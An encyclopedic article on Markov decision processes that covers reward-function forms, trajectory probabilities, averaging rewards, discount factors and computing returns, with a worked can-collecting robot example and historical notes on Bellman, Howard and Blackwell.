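# The Markov decision process with a fixed reward function, and how it scores trajectories

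## What a Markov decision process contains

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision maker that acts one step at a time, with results that depend partly on chance. At each step, the decision maker observes the current situation and picks an action. The action affects the probabilities of what situation comes next, and the decision maker receives a number, the reward. Mathematicians and operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as when to inspect or replace a worn machine. It later became the usual starting point of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns how to act from rewards.

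### The agent and its environment

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. Engineers call much the same pair the controller and the plant. At step t the environment is in state s_t and the agent chooses an action a_t. The environment moves to a new state s_{t+1}, the agent receives the reward r_t for that move, and the process repeats from s_{t+1}. Sutton and Barto write the reward for the action at time t as R_{t+1}, because it arrives with the next state, while many other authors write r_t. Anyone copying a formula from one book into another therefore has to check which numbering it uses.

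The loop is very general. A step can be any successive stage of a decision and need not last a fixed time. In the book's third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the examples of actions range from setting the voltages on a robot arm's motors to choosing whether to go to graduate school. States can be raw sensor readings, symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room, or records of what happened earlier.

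Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so the boundary between the two is usually not the surface of a body. A robot's motors, joints and sensors belong to the environment, and so does the computation of its reward. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, just as a person can know how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

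One of the chapter's examples is a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The agent makes only the high-level decision, based on the battery's charge: search for cans, stand still and wait for someone to bring one, or go back to the base and recharge. Separate components steer the robot and move its gripper, and these are part of the agent's environment.

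### The parts of the tuple

Written out in full, an MDP is a list of six items, which mathematicians call a tuple.

- S is the set of states. The robot has two, high and low, for the charge of its battery.
- A is the set of actions, or A(s) where the choice depends on the state. The robot can search or wait in either state. It can recharge only from low, since recharging a full battery would be pointless.
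- P(s'|s,a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. For each pair of s and a these probabilities add up to 1.
- R(s,a,s') is the reward function, a fixed rule that gives a number to each transition from s to s' under action a.
- gamma is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now.
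- mu(s) is the starting distribution, the probability that a run begins in state s. If the robot always leaves its base with a charged battery, mu(high) = 1.

Authors cut this list in different ways. Puterman and Chan (2021) name five basic components: decision epochs (the moments at which the agent chooses), states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Neither the discount factor nor the starting distribution is among them. Sutton and Barto instead fold P and R into one function, p(s',r|s,a), the probability of the next state and the reward together. Summing it over all rewards gives back P(s'|s,a), and averaging the reward over the cases that end in s' gives

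R(s,a,s') = sum over r of r × p(s',r|s,a) / P(s'|s,a).

The combined form suits problems in which the reward itself varies from one occasion to the next. Keeping P and R separate helps someone writing or judging a model distinguish what the environment does (P) from how the modeller scores it (R).

The robot's reward for searching is the expected number of cans, with each can counting as one unit, so a particular search may turn up none or several. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses symbols for this expected number, the corresponding number for waiting, and the two probabilities that govern the battery. It fixes only the rewards for a rescue (−3) and for recharging (0). Suppose that searching brings in 2 cans on average and waiting brings in 1, and that a search begun on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.9, while one begun on a low battery leaves it low with probability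 0.6. Setting gamma to 0.9 completes the model.

| State s | Action a | Next state s' | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.9 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.1 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| high | wait | low | 0 | – |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | wait | high | 0 | – |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |
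| low | recharge | low | 0 | – |

Transitions with probability zero need no reward, because they never happen. One row looks odd because the robot searches on a low battery and ends up with a high one. This happens when the battery runs flat and someone rescues the robot and recharges it. The robot is assumed to collect no cans on such a step, so the reward is −3 rather than 2 − 3 = −1.

### Policies, trajectories and their probabilities

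The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, a rule pi(a|s) that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy is not part of the tuple. Puterman and Chan leave policies out of the definition of the model and derive them from its components. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The robot has six deterministic policies, because it has two choices when the battery is high and three when it is low. It also has infinitely many policies that mix actions at random.

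A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run: s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, and so on. Sutton and Barto also include the rewards, but this is unnecessary when R(s,a,s') is fixed, because the states and actions determine the rewards.

How likely a trajectory is follows from the definitions by the chain rule of probability. The run starts in s_0 with probability mu(s_0). The agent then picks a_0 with probability pi(a_0|s_0), the environment moves to s_1 with probability P(s_1|s_0,a_0), and the last two factors repeat at every step. For a run of H steps,

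Pr(trajectory) = mu(s_0) × pi(a_0|s_0) × P(s_1|s_0,a_0) × pi(a_1|s_1) × P(s_2|s_1,a_1) × … × pi(a_{H-1}|s_{H-1}) × P(s_H|s_{H-1},a_{H-1}).

For example, a robot might always search when its battery is high and, when it is low, search or recharge with probability 0.5 each. One possible three-step run is high, search, high, search, low, recharge, high, which has probability 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.045. Another run passes through the same four states, but the robot searches at the third step and needs a rescue. This run has probability 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.018. The rewards are 2, 2 and 0 along the first run, and 2, 2 and −3 along the second.

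The product does not include R, so the second run would still have probability 0.018 under this policy if the penalty for a rescue were 300 instead of 3. Long-run frequencies under a fixed policy don't depend on R either. A robot that searches in both states drops from high to low battery with probability 0.1 and returns with probability 0.4, so in the long run it spends one fifth of its steps on a low battery. It therefore needs a rescue on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of all steps.

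So the reward function scores trajectories without producing them. It can affect behaviour only through the policy, when a designer or a learning algorithm adds up the discounted rewards along trajectories (the return) and changes pi in response. Raising the penalty for a rescue is a good reason to stop searching on a low battery, but the robot behaves the same way until someone or something changes the policy. This remains true with the combined function p(s',r|s,a), which gives each reward a probability, because the next step still depends only on the new state and the new action, not on the reward just received.

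### The Markov property

Each transition factor in the product depends only on the latest state and action. Given s_t and a_t, the earlier states and actions don't help predict s_{t+1}. This is called the Markov property, after the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov.

Sutton and Barto treat the Markov property as a restriction on the state, not as a claim about the world. The property can hold even in offices and factories, where the past plainly matters, as long as the state includes every aspect of the past that makes a difference to the future. The course notes *Markov Decision Problems* borrow an illustration from classical mechanics. The positions and momenta of a body, together with its inertia and the torques on it, are enough to predict where it will be, with no record of how it got there. A photograph of a ball in mid-air is not enough, even though the ball obeys the same laws,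 because the photograph shows its position but not its velocity.

The robot's two battery levels can fail in the same way. A real battery might drop from high to low on exactly the tenth search after every charge. Nine searches in ten would leave it high, so someone who logged the searches would get a correct average of 0.9 and enter it in the table. But in the resulting model, the battery drops to low on the first search one time in ten, and it stays high through ten searches in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The real battery never does either. Adding a counter of searches since the last charge to the state fixes this, because the counter determines exactly when the battery drops.

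The earliest paper under the model's name, Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), uses a state of this kind. Bellman considered a machine that can fail at any of k places, with chances of failure that rise or fall with the number of items produced. The state is a list of the number of items produced since each place was last examined, and the rest of the machine's history can be ignored.

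Each variable added to the state multiplies the number of states, so the work of solving the model exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. Even when the state is Markov, a model can be too large to solve exactly. Sutton and Barto say the Markov property presents no problem in backgammon, but the game has about 10^20 states, and they estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. Modellers therefore often settle for a state that is only roughly Markov. The numbers in P are then averages over different histories that lead to the same state, as with the battery.

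### Where the model came from

The pieces came together over about a decade. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, described multi-stage decision processes: a system whose condition a set of state variables records, and a series of times at which someone must decide what to do with it. His paper of 1957 then studied the recurrence

f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + sum over j of a_ij(q) × f_{N-1}(j) ].

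In modern terms, i and j are states, q is an action, a_ij(q) is the transition probability P(j|i,q), and b_i(q) is the expected immediate reward. The best total over N steps is the maximum, over actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the expected best total over the remaining N − 1 steps. Bellman used no discount factor. He proved that when every state can lead to every other with at least some minimum probability, the best total grows in proportion to N at a rate that does not depend on the starting state.

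Ronald Howard came to Markov decision processes while working on how Sears, Roebuck and Company should mail its catalogues. Howard (2002) recalled a model with about 50 states and one transition each season, in which the reward for a transition was the marginal profit it brought minus the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy differed from the one with the highest immediate return, and the model predicted that it would raise profitability by a few percent, worth several million dollars a year. Later results from the full set of customers closely matched the predictions. Howard had found the policy by value iteration, which repeatedly applies a recurrence like Bellman's, but he suspected there was a more direct method. After about six months he had developed policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. He did not know at the time that Bellman had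 published related ideas, though he said his adviser might have known.

The book that followed, Howard (1960), introduces Markov processes with only states and transition probabilities in its first chapter, adds rewards in the second, and adds alternatives to choose between in the third. This order fits the trajectory formula, in which the process can run without a reward. Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* gave a definition close to the modern one, with finite sets of states and actions, an income i(s,a), a transition probability q(s'|s,a) and a discount factor of at least 0 and below 1. Blackwell's income depends on the state and the action, whereas Howard's reward in the catalogue problem also depends on the next state.

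Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook was the main reference for later readers. Cambridge University Press calls it influential and presents *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning*, by Puterman and Chan (2026), as a successor that uses one notation for both fields.

Reinforcement learning, which also has roots in the psychology of trial and error, adopted the model slowly. John Andreae's 1969 work is the earliest that Sutton and Barto know of to discuss reinforcement learning in terms of MDPs. They credit Chris Watkins with the most influential integration of the two, in 1989, and other researchers widely adopted his treatment. The model is still taught early. For example, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) introduces it in the second chapter, well before the chapters on training language models from human feedback.

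## Choosing what the reward function depends on

The robot's reward table has a column for the next state, but the reward depends on it only when the robot searches with a low battery. The reward is then 2 if the charge holds and −3 if the robot has to be rescued. The modeler has to decide whether the reward function takes the next state as an argument, and this case is enough to show what that decision affects.

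### The forms and who uses them

The simplest form is R(s), which assigns one number to each state. It suits goals about the condition of a system, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees. With R(s,a), a modeller can also penalize the action, for example for the fuel it burns. R(s,a,s') also depends on the next state, which is the outcome of the action. The joint distribution p(s',r|s,a) also covers rewards that can vary even when the state, the action and the next state are all the same.

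If the robot's only states are high and low battery, R(s) can't represent its rewards, because waiting and recharging on a low battery give different rewards. A reward on pairs of states, R(s,s'), can't either, because a recharge and a rescue both take the battery from low to high, but the recharge gives 0 and the rescue −3. *T-Learning* (2012) uses R(s,s') in its learning rules. It treats the three-argument function as the general case and says that in practice, rewards in most environments depend on a single variable, usually the state.

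Later textbooks and papers differ on the reward function's arguments, as Blackwell, Howard, and Sutton and Barto did. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a deterministic function of state and action, and uses the joint distribution when rewards are random. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define the reward on full transitions. They call the choice of arguments "usually a formality" when someone is modelling a task, since extra states can make up for missing arguments. They treat the choice more carefully when a reward function is learned from data, because the data may contain nothing about the extra states. A two-argument function then amounts to assuming that the outcome doesn't matter.

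### Converting between forms

A reward function is easy to rewrite in a form with more arguments. R(s,a) can be written as R(s,a,s') by giving every next state s' the same reward, R(s,a). R(s,a,s') can be written as a joint distribution p(s',r|s,a) that equals P(s'|s,a) when r = R(s,a,s') and 0 for every other r.

Removing the next state means taking an average, weighted by the transition probabilities:

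r(s,a) = sum over s' of P(s'|s,a) × R(s,a,s').

From the joint distribution, the same quantity is the sum over s' and r of r × p(s',r|s,a). For a search on a low battery,

r(low,search) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.

Replacing the one-step reward with the constant 0 keeps the mean but reduces the variance from 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × (−3)² = 6 to 0.

R(s,a,s') already contains an average, because the 2 is an expected number of cans. Suppose a search on a low battery that ends without a rescue collects 1 can or 3 cans with equal probability. The forms then compare as follows.

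| Form | Reward for searching on a low battery | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(s',r\|s,a) | 1, 3 or −3, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| R(s,a,s') | 2 or −3, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 6 |
| r(s,a) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What averaging preserves

Replacing R(s,a,s') by r(s,a) leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. The argument takes three steps. Given the state s_t and the action a_t, the expected reward of step t is r(s_t,a_t), by definition. The starting distribution, the policy and P determine how likely each pair of state and action is at step t, and none of them involves the reward, so both reward functions give the same expected reward at that step. Multiplying by gamma^t and adding up the steps gives

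E[sum over t of gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})] = sum over t of gamma^t E[r(s_t,a_t)].

*Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) uses this argument for runs that never end, where the rewards must be bounded so that the expectation and the infinite sum can be swapped.

Averaging the reward does change the returns of single trajectories. If the robot searches three times, the battery drops to low on the second search, and the third ends in a rescue, the return with gamma at 0.9 is 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × (−3) = 1.37. If the battery had held on the third search, the return would have been 5.42. The averaged reward gives 3.8 in both cases, which is the correct mean (0.6 × 5.42 + 0.4 × 1.37) but not the return of either run. A robot that recharged at the third step would also get 3.8, so someone sorting the logs by averaged return could not tell a recharge from a rescue.

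The choice between R(s,a,s') and its average r(s,a) matters when people judge individual runs. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much unlimited data of various kinds would reveal about a reward function. Even a table of expected returns for every state and action can't reveal changes to R(s,a,s') that keep the averages r(s,a) the same, which they call S'-redistribution. Comparisons between pieces of trajectories can determine R(s,a,s') exactly for every transition that can occur, provided that the evaluator's mistakes follow a known pattern in which they are more frequent when the two returns are closer. A person who compares a logged rescue with a logged recharge therefore provides information that a table of expected returns doesn't contain.

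The choice also matters when the goal concerns risk. Ma and Yu (2016), in *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk*, gave the example of a small shop that has room for two items of stock, starts empty and trades for two periods. An order costs 4 plus 2 per item, a sale brings in 8, and an item left at the end is worth 1. Demand is 0, 1 or 2 items with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If the empty shop orders two items, the reward for the period is −8, 0 or 8, with an average of 0. Replacing each reward with its average over demand does not change the best policy for the expected total, but it lowers the best achievable chance of a total of at least 7.5 from 0.6875 to 0.25.

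In this case averaging makes the target look harder to reach than it is. It can make a low target look easier to reach, because it removes bad outcomes as well as good ones. Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar shop over a long run under one fixed policy, with a charge for holding stock and a discount factor of 0.95. They estimated the distribution of the return from its mean and variance and compared it with simulated runs. The largest gap between the estimated and simulated cumulative probabilities was about 0.145 with averaged rewards and 0.012 with the full ones. They also point out that a modeller can average rewards without meaning to. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the expected return of each action in each state, has this effect. *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*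 (2023) says that the averaged reward is enough under most notions of optimality, but that some criteria need the version that depends on the next state.

### The transition probabilities inside the average

The averaged reward r(s,a) depends on the transition probabilities P, so it is only correct for the environment it was computed for. Suppose the robot gets a better battery, and a search on a low charge now leaves it low with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. The average reward for that search rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.5, but a table of the old averages still lists it as 0. R(s,a,s') needs no change, because a rescue still gives a reward of −3 and only its probability has fallen.

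Using the outdated average reward of 0 for searching changes the robot's behaviour. Recharging also gives a reward of 0 and always leads to a high battery, so a planner that combined the new P with the old average would never search when the battery is low. With the correct average of 1.5, searching is narrowly the best action at a discount factor of 0.9.

The problem is worse if someone has to reconstruct the original R(s,a,s') from the averages. Let x be the reward when the battery stays low and y the reward for a rescue. The old average only requires that 0.6x + 0.4y = 0. The true values, x = 2 and y = −3, satisfy this equation, but so do x = −4 and y = 6, which would reward the robot for running flat. Averages from the old battery can't distinguish the two pairs, even though with the new battery the true values average 1.5 and the false ones average −3.

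Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. For any reward function and any two sets of transition probabilities, there is another reward function that has the same averages as the original under the first set and any averages one likes under the second, for every state and action whose probabilities differ. As in the example, two different probability distributions give two independent equations, so a solution always exists. They have in mind a program that learns a reward in a simulator and then uses it in the real world, where the dynamics are slightly different. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeats the result and draws the same conclusion, that the learned reward is essentially unconstrained in the new environment.

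The result holds only when the reward depends on the next state. If it doesn't, as with the robot's reward of 1 for waiting, R(s,a) contains no average and stays correct when the transition probabilities change. The three-argument form may also need updating after some changes. The table has no reward for waiting with a high battery and ending up with a low one, because that never happens. If an old battery began to lose charge while the robot waited, someone would have to add that reward.

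### Moving the outcome into the state

Some algorithms and formulas accept only R(s) or R(s,a). A modeller can use them without averaging rewards by adding the missing information to the state, which is called state augmentation.

For the robot, recording the last reward next to the battery level is enough. This gives six states: high with 2, 1, 0 or −3, and low with 2 or 1. The new R(s) is the recorded reward. A run starts in high with 0, which is also the state after a recharge. Ma and Yu's general construction records the whole last transition (old state, action, new state and reward) and adds a starting state for each original state. They prove that every policy in the original model has a counterpart in the enlarged one with the same distribution of returns, so the variance is unchanged. But for the robot, their formula gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 + 2 = 50 states, most of which never occur.

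A factor of gamma slips in along the way. In the original model the reward for moving from s_0 to s_1 has weight 1. In the enlarged model the same number belongs to the state at time 1, where its weight is gamma. Every later reward is one step late as well, so the return becomes

0 + gamma × r_0 + gamma² × r_1 + … = gamma × G.

The run that ended in a rescue now scores 1.233 instead of 1.37. Ma and Yu correct for this by dividing every reward by gamma, which turns 2 into 2.22 and −3 into −3.33. If the run has a fixed number of steps H, the sum must also include the state at time H, or it omits the last reward.

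Multiplying every reward by the same discount factor doesn't change which policy is best. But if a model counts some rewards on departure and others on arrival, only the arrival rewards get the extra factor, and the best policy can change. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and an action costs 1.9 and brings in 2, for a gain of 0.1. If the model counts the cost on departure and the income on arrival, it scores the action at −1.9 + 0.9 × 2 = −0.1, which is a loss.

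An exercise on aimacode, a site that accompanies Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, is to convert R(s,a,s') to R(s,a), and then to R(s), while keeping the same optimal policies. One solution adds an intermediate state that records s, a and s'. The agent enters this state with probability P(s'|s,a), receives the reward there, and then moves to s' whatever action it takes. Each original step now takes two steps, so the discount factor per step must be the square root of gamma, which is about 0.949 when gamma is 0.9. The reward arrives half an original step late, so the modeller divides it by the same square root.

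### Two ways of numbering rewards

Mixing the R_{t+1} notation of *Finite Markov Decision Processes* with the r_t notation used elsewhere can also introduce an extra gamma. The return is r_0 + gamma × r_1 + gamma² × r_2 and so on if the first reward of a run is written r_0, and the same return is R_1 + gamma × R_2 + gamma² × R_3 and so on if that reward is written R_1.

The two sums agree because r_t and R_{t+1} are the same number:

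G = sum over t from 0 to H−1 of gamma^t r_t = sum over t from 1 to H of gamma^(t−1) R_t.

Combining the index from one convention with the exponent from the other causes mistakes. For example, summing gamma^t R_t from t = 1 gives a total that is too small by a factor of gamma. Ma and Yu's 2018 paper makes the opposite mistake in its introduction, where it starts the sum of gamma^(t−1) R_t at t = 0, which would give a reward R_0 a weight above 1. Its definitions start the sum at t = 1.

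The first reward can have a weight of 1 even if it arrives only when the agent reaches the next state, because the exponent counts the steps completed before the action. This fits a problem sheet from Princeton University, which describes R(s,a,s') as a reward that the agent receives on reaching s'. A one-step run is a good test of the weighting. A single search on a high battery should return 2, and if the program prints 1.8, it has discounted the reward once too often.

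### Common errors

Authors often define one form of the reward function and then reason with another. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) defines the reward as R(s,a,s'). A few pages later, it describes a stationary environment, one whose rules stay the same over time, as one in which the same state and action always give the same R(s,a). This is true of the average reward, but the reward as defined also depends on the next state, so the test has to include the next state too. Someone who applied the test without it to the robot's log would find that a low-battery search gave a reward of 2 on Monday and −3 on Tuesday, and might conclude that the environment had changed.

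A similar confusion arises when a program logs each reward one row too late. The −3 for a rescue then appears beside the robot's next action, which it takes with a high battery. This error is easy to recognise because the log contains a penalty for a state and action that can't produce one.

Modellers commonly make two mistakes when averaging. One is to take an unweighted mean of 2 and −3, which gives −0.5 instead of 0. The other is to compute the correct average and then subtract 3 again whenever a rescue happens, which lowers the average for a low-battery search to 0 − 0.4 × 3 = −1.2. With either mistake, the mean reward in a long simulation will differ from the mean in the table or log the rewards came from.

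Rewards at the end of a run need particular care when the modeller switches from rewarding moves to rewarding states. The online tutorial *MDP* quotes a grid example from Russell and Norvig in which moving into one of two final squares gives a reward of +1 or −1 and every other move gives −0.04. Many programs represent a final square as a state that leads back to itself forever. If the modeller rewrites the reward as R(s) = 1 for the good square, the agent then collects 1 at every step, which adds up to 10 when gamma is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues rule this out by requiring a reward of 0 for staying in a final state. Without this rule, the computed values near the goal exceed 1, the most any run should earn, and the −0.04 per move has almost no influence on the route.

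## Computing the return of a trajectory

The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards. To compute it, a modeller has to decide how many steps the sum covers, how large the discount factor gamma is, and what happens to the sum when the trajectory stops. These decisions change the scores of trajectories, and some also change which action is best.

### Finite runs, endless runs and episodes

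If every run lasts H steps, the return is

G = r_0 + gamma × r_1 + gamma² × r_2 + … + gamma^(H−1) × r_{H−1}.

When a run lasts at most H steps, this sum is always finite, so gamma can be 1, which makes the return a plain total of the rewards. If runs never end, H is infinite and gamma has to be below 1. With gamma at 1, a robot that waits forever would collect 1 + 1 + 1 and so on. A robot that keeps searching and recharging would collect more per step, but both totals would be infinite, so their returns couldn't be used to rank them. In *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) use no discount for runs of at most H steps and a gamma strictly between 0 and 1 for endless runs, but they add that a finite run can have a discount too.

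Many runs, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, end at a time that nobody fixes in advance. Researchers call these runs episodes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* represents the end of an episode as a move into an absorbing state, the kind of zero-reward final state described earlier. An episode that ends after three steps then has the rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, 0, 0, 0 and so on, so its return is the same whether the sum stops at the third reward or runs to infinity. Gamma can be 1 as long as every episode ends.

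### Forwards and backwards

Let G_t be the return from step t onwards, with the reward of step t at full weight:

G_t = r_t + gamma × r_{t+1} + gamma² × r_{t+2} + …

Every term after the first contains a factor of gamma. Taking out that factor leaves r_{t+1} + gamma × r_{t+2} + …, which is G_{t+1}. So

G_t = r_t + gamma × G_{t+1},

and G_H = 0 at the end of a run of H steps.

Suppose the can-collecting robot starts with its battery high and searches three times. The first search drains the battery to low, the second leaves it low, and the third runs it flat, so someone has to rescue the robot. It then waits for one step. With gamma at 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

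| t | State | Action | Next state | r_t | 0.9^t | Weighted reward | G_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | high | search | low | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.099 |
| 1 | low | search | low | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.11 |
| 2 | low | search | high | −3 | 0.81 | −2.43 | −2.1 |
| 3 | high | wait | high | 1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 1 |

Working forwards means adding up the weighted rewards: 2 + 1.8 − 2.43 + 0.729 = 2.099. Working backwards starts from G_4 = 0 and fills in the last column from the bottom:

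- G_3 = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- G_2 = −3 + 0.9 × 1 = −2.1
- G_1 = 2 + 0.9 × (−2.1) = 0.11
- G_0 = 2 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 2.099

The backward pass gives the return from every step of the trajectory without computing powers of gamma. Many learning algorithms need these returns because they evaluate each action by the rewards that came after it.

### How large a return can get

If no reward is larger in size than r_max, the return of an endless run can't be larger in size than r_max × (1 + gamma + gamma² + …). Multiplying the first n terms of this series by 1 − gamma cancels everything except 1 − gamma^n. With gamma below 1, gamma^n shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the whole series adds up to 1/(1 − gamma) and

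|G| ≤ r_max / (1 − gamma).

The robot's rewards range from −3, for a rescue, to 2, so at gamma = 0.9 its returns lie between −30 and 20. If a program computes a value of 45 for some state, either the rewards or the discounting must be wrong.

By the same argument, the rewards from step H onwards change the return by at most gamma^H × r_max/(1 − gamma). For the robot, this bound drops below 0.01 at H = 76. Course notes from the University of Alberta call the number of steps needed for a chosen accuracy the effective horizon. It is often approximated as 1/(1 − gamma), which is 10 steps here, but the first 10 steps account for only 65% of the total weight (1 − 0.9^10).

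The series can also be used to score some endless runs by hand. If the robot waits forever after its rescue, the return from step 3 is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The recursion then gives returns of 6 from step 2, 7.4 from step 1 and 8.66 from step 0. The return from step 0 is only 2.099 when the run ends after a single wait.

### What gamma stands for

Authors justify the discount factor in several ways, and not all of them help to pick a number.

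Gamma is justified mathematically because it keeps an endless sum finite. Any gamma below 1 does this, so the justification applies equally to 0.5 and 0.9999. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls this interpretation unsatisfactory because it does not address the role of discounting.

When the rewards are money, a preference for early reward can be used to calculate gamma. If money earns interest at a rate rho per step, then gamma = 1/(1 + rho). At 5% a year, this gives about 0.952 for yearly steps and 0.99987 for daily ones, so gamma is hard to interpret without knowing the length of a step. If the robot makes a decision every ten minutes, a gamma of 0.9 makes a can collected in an hour worth 0.53 of a can collected now, a steeper discount than most offices would choose.

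Gamma can also represent the probability that a run continues after each step, whatever the state and action. The run then reaches step t with probability gamma^t, so the expected undiscounted total is the sum of gamma^t × r_t, which is the discounted return. With a gamma of 0.9, the robot has a 10% chance of being scrapped after each decision and makes ten decisions on average. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* calculates gamma for a process that takes one step an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. That is 175,200 steps, so gamma^175,200 = 0.7 and gamma is about 0.999998.

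This reading requires the chance of stopping to be the same everywhere. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that it may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. If the robot mostly breaks down when its battery runs flat, the breakdown belongs in P, as a transition to an absorbing state, and a modeller who puts it into gamma hides the danger of searching on a low battery. (Some authors keep the notation of a discount but let it vary with the transition.)

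The chance of stopping must also be known. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) considers a stopping rate that is constant but uncertain, and models the uncertainty with a gamma distribution (unrelated to the discount factor). The expected chance of surviving to time t is then (beta/(beta + t))^alpha, where alpha and beta are the distribution's parameters. This gives hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on later rewards falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The decline slows because a run that has already lasted a long time probably has a low stopping rate, so its next step is less likely to be its last.

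Finally, gamma can be chosen to help an algorithm learn. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a general observation that neural networks perform much more stably with a lower gamma than with gamma = 1, even if the objective has no discount. A lower gamma gives less weight to distant rewards, which are the hardest to predict. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) points out that most leading algorithms optimize a discounted sum, while their developers judge them by total or average reward. In that case, gamma is a setting of the algorithm, like a learning rate, and the model should include a separate definition of the return used for evaluation.

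A modeller with a real interest rate or failure rate can calculate gamma from it. The Alberta notes suggest that others decide how many steps ahead should matter and calculate gamma from that. For example, if the first 100 steps should carry 95% of the weight, gamma^100 = 0.05 and gamma is about 0.97. The notes also say it is more honest to admit that a discounted objective may not represent the problem accurately.

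### When gamma changes the best action

A rough choice of gamma does no harm if the same policy is best across the whole plausible range. For the robot this is easy to check. Consider the policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, and let x be its expected return from a high battery. A recharge gives 0 and takes one step, so the expected return from a low battery is gamma × x. Then

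x = 2 + gamma × (0.9 × x + 0.1 × gamma × x),

which gives

x = 2 / ((1 − gamma) × (1 + 0.1 × gamma)).

With a low battery, the robot can recharge, for an expected return of gamma × x, or wait forever, for a return of 1/(1 − gamma). Both returns contain the factor 1/(1 − gamma), which cancels when they are compared, so recharging is better when 2 × gamma > 1 + 0.1 × gamma, or gamma > 1/1.9 (about 0.526). Searching on a low battery has the same expected reward as recharging, 0, but often leaves the battery low, so it is never better than recharging.

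| gamma | Waiting forever on a low battery | Recharging, then searching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.905 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.830 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16.51 |

The office and the battery are the same in every row. If gamma = 0.5, a robot that drains its battery once will stand in the corridor forever, which is the correct solution of the model.

The robot's best policy changes only once, but in other models it can change back. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, give an example in which one action brings 1 immediately and another brings 0, then 6, then −8. The second action is worth 6 × gamma − 8 × gamma². This exceeds 1 only when gamma is between 1/4 and 1/2, so the first action is better for both impatient and patient agents. They prove that two policies can alternate like this any number of times, at any chosen values of gamma. *Blackwell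 optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states the classical result that, in a model with finitely many states and actions, the range of gamma from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Solving the model at only two values of gamma can therefore miss a segment between them.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

For tasks without end, such as routing internet traffic or keeping a data centre cool, one alternative to discounting is to rank policies by their average reward. This is the limit, as T grows, of a policy's expected total reward over T steps divided by T. The robot that searches when high and recharges when low makes ten searches per charge on average and then spends one step recharging, so it earns 20 cans in 11 steps, or 1.82 per step. A robot that always searches averages 1.6, and one that waits whenever its battery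 is low averages 1.

The average is unaffected by anything that happens only for a limited time. If the robot waited for its first thousand steps and then began to search and recharge, it would lose hundreds of cans and still average 1.82. Blackwell optimality, named after David Blackwell, is stricter. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximizes the discounted return from every state for all values of gamma between some threshold and 1. Every such policy also has the best average reward, but a policy with the best average reward need not be Blackwell-optimal.

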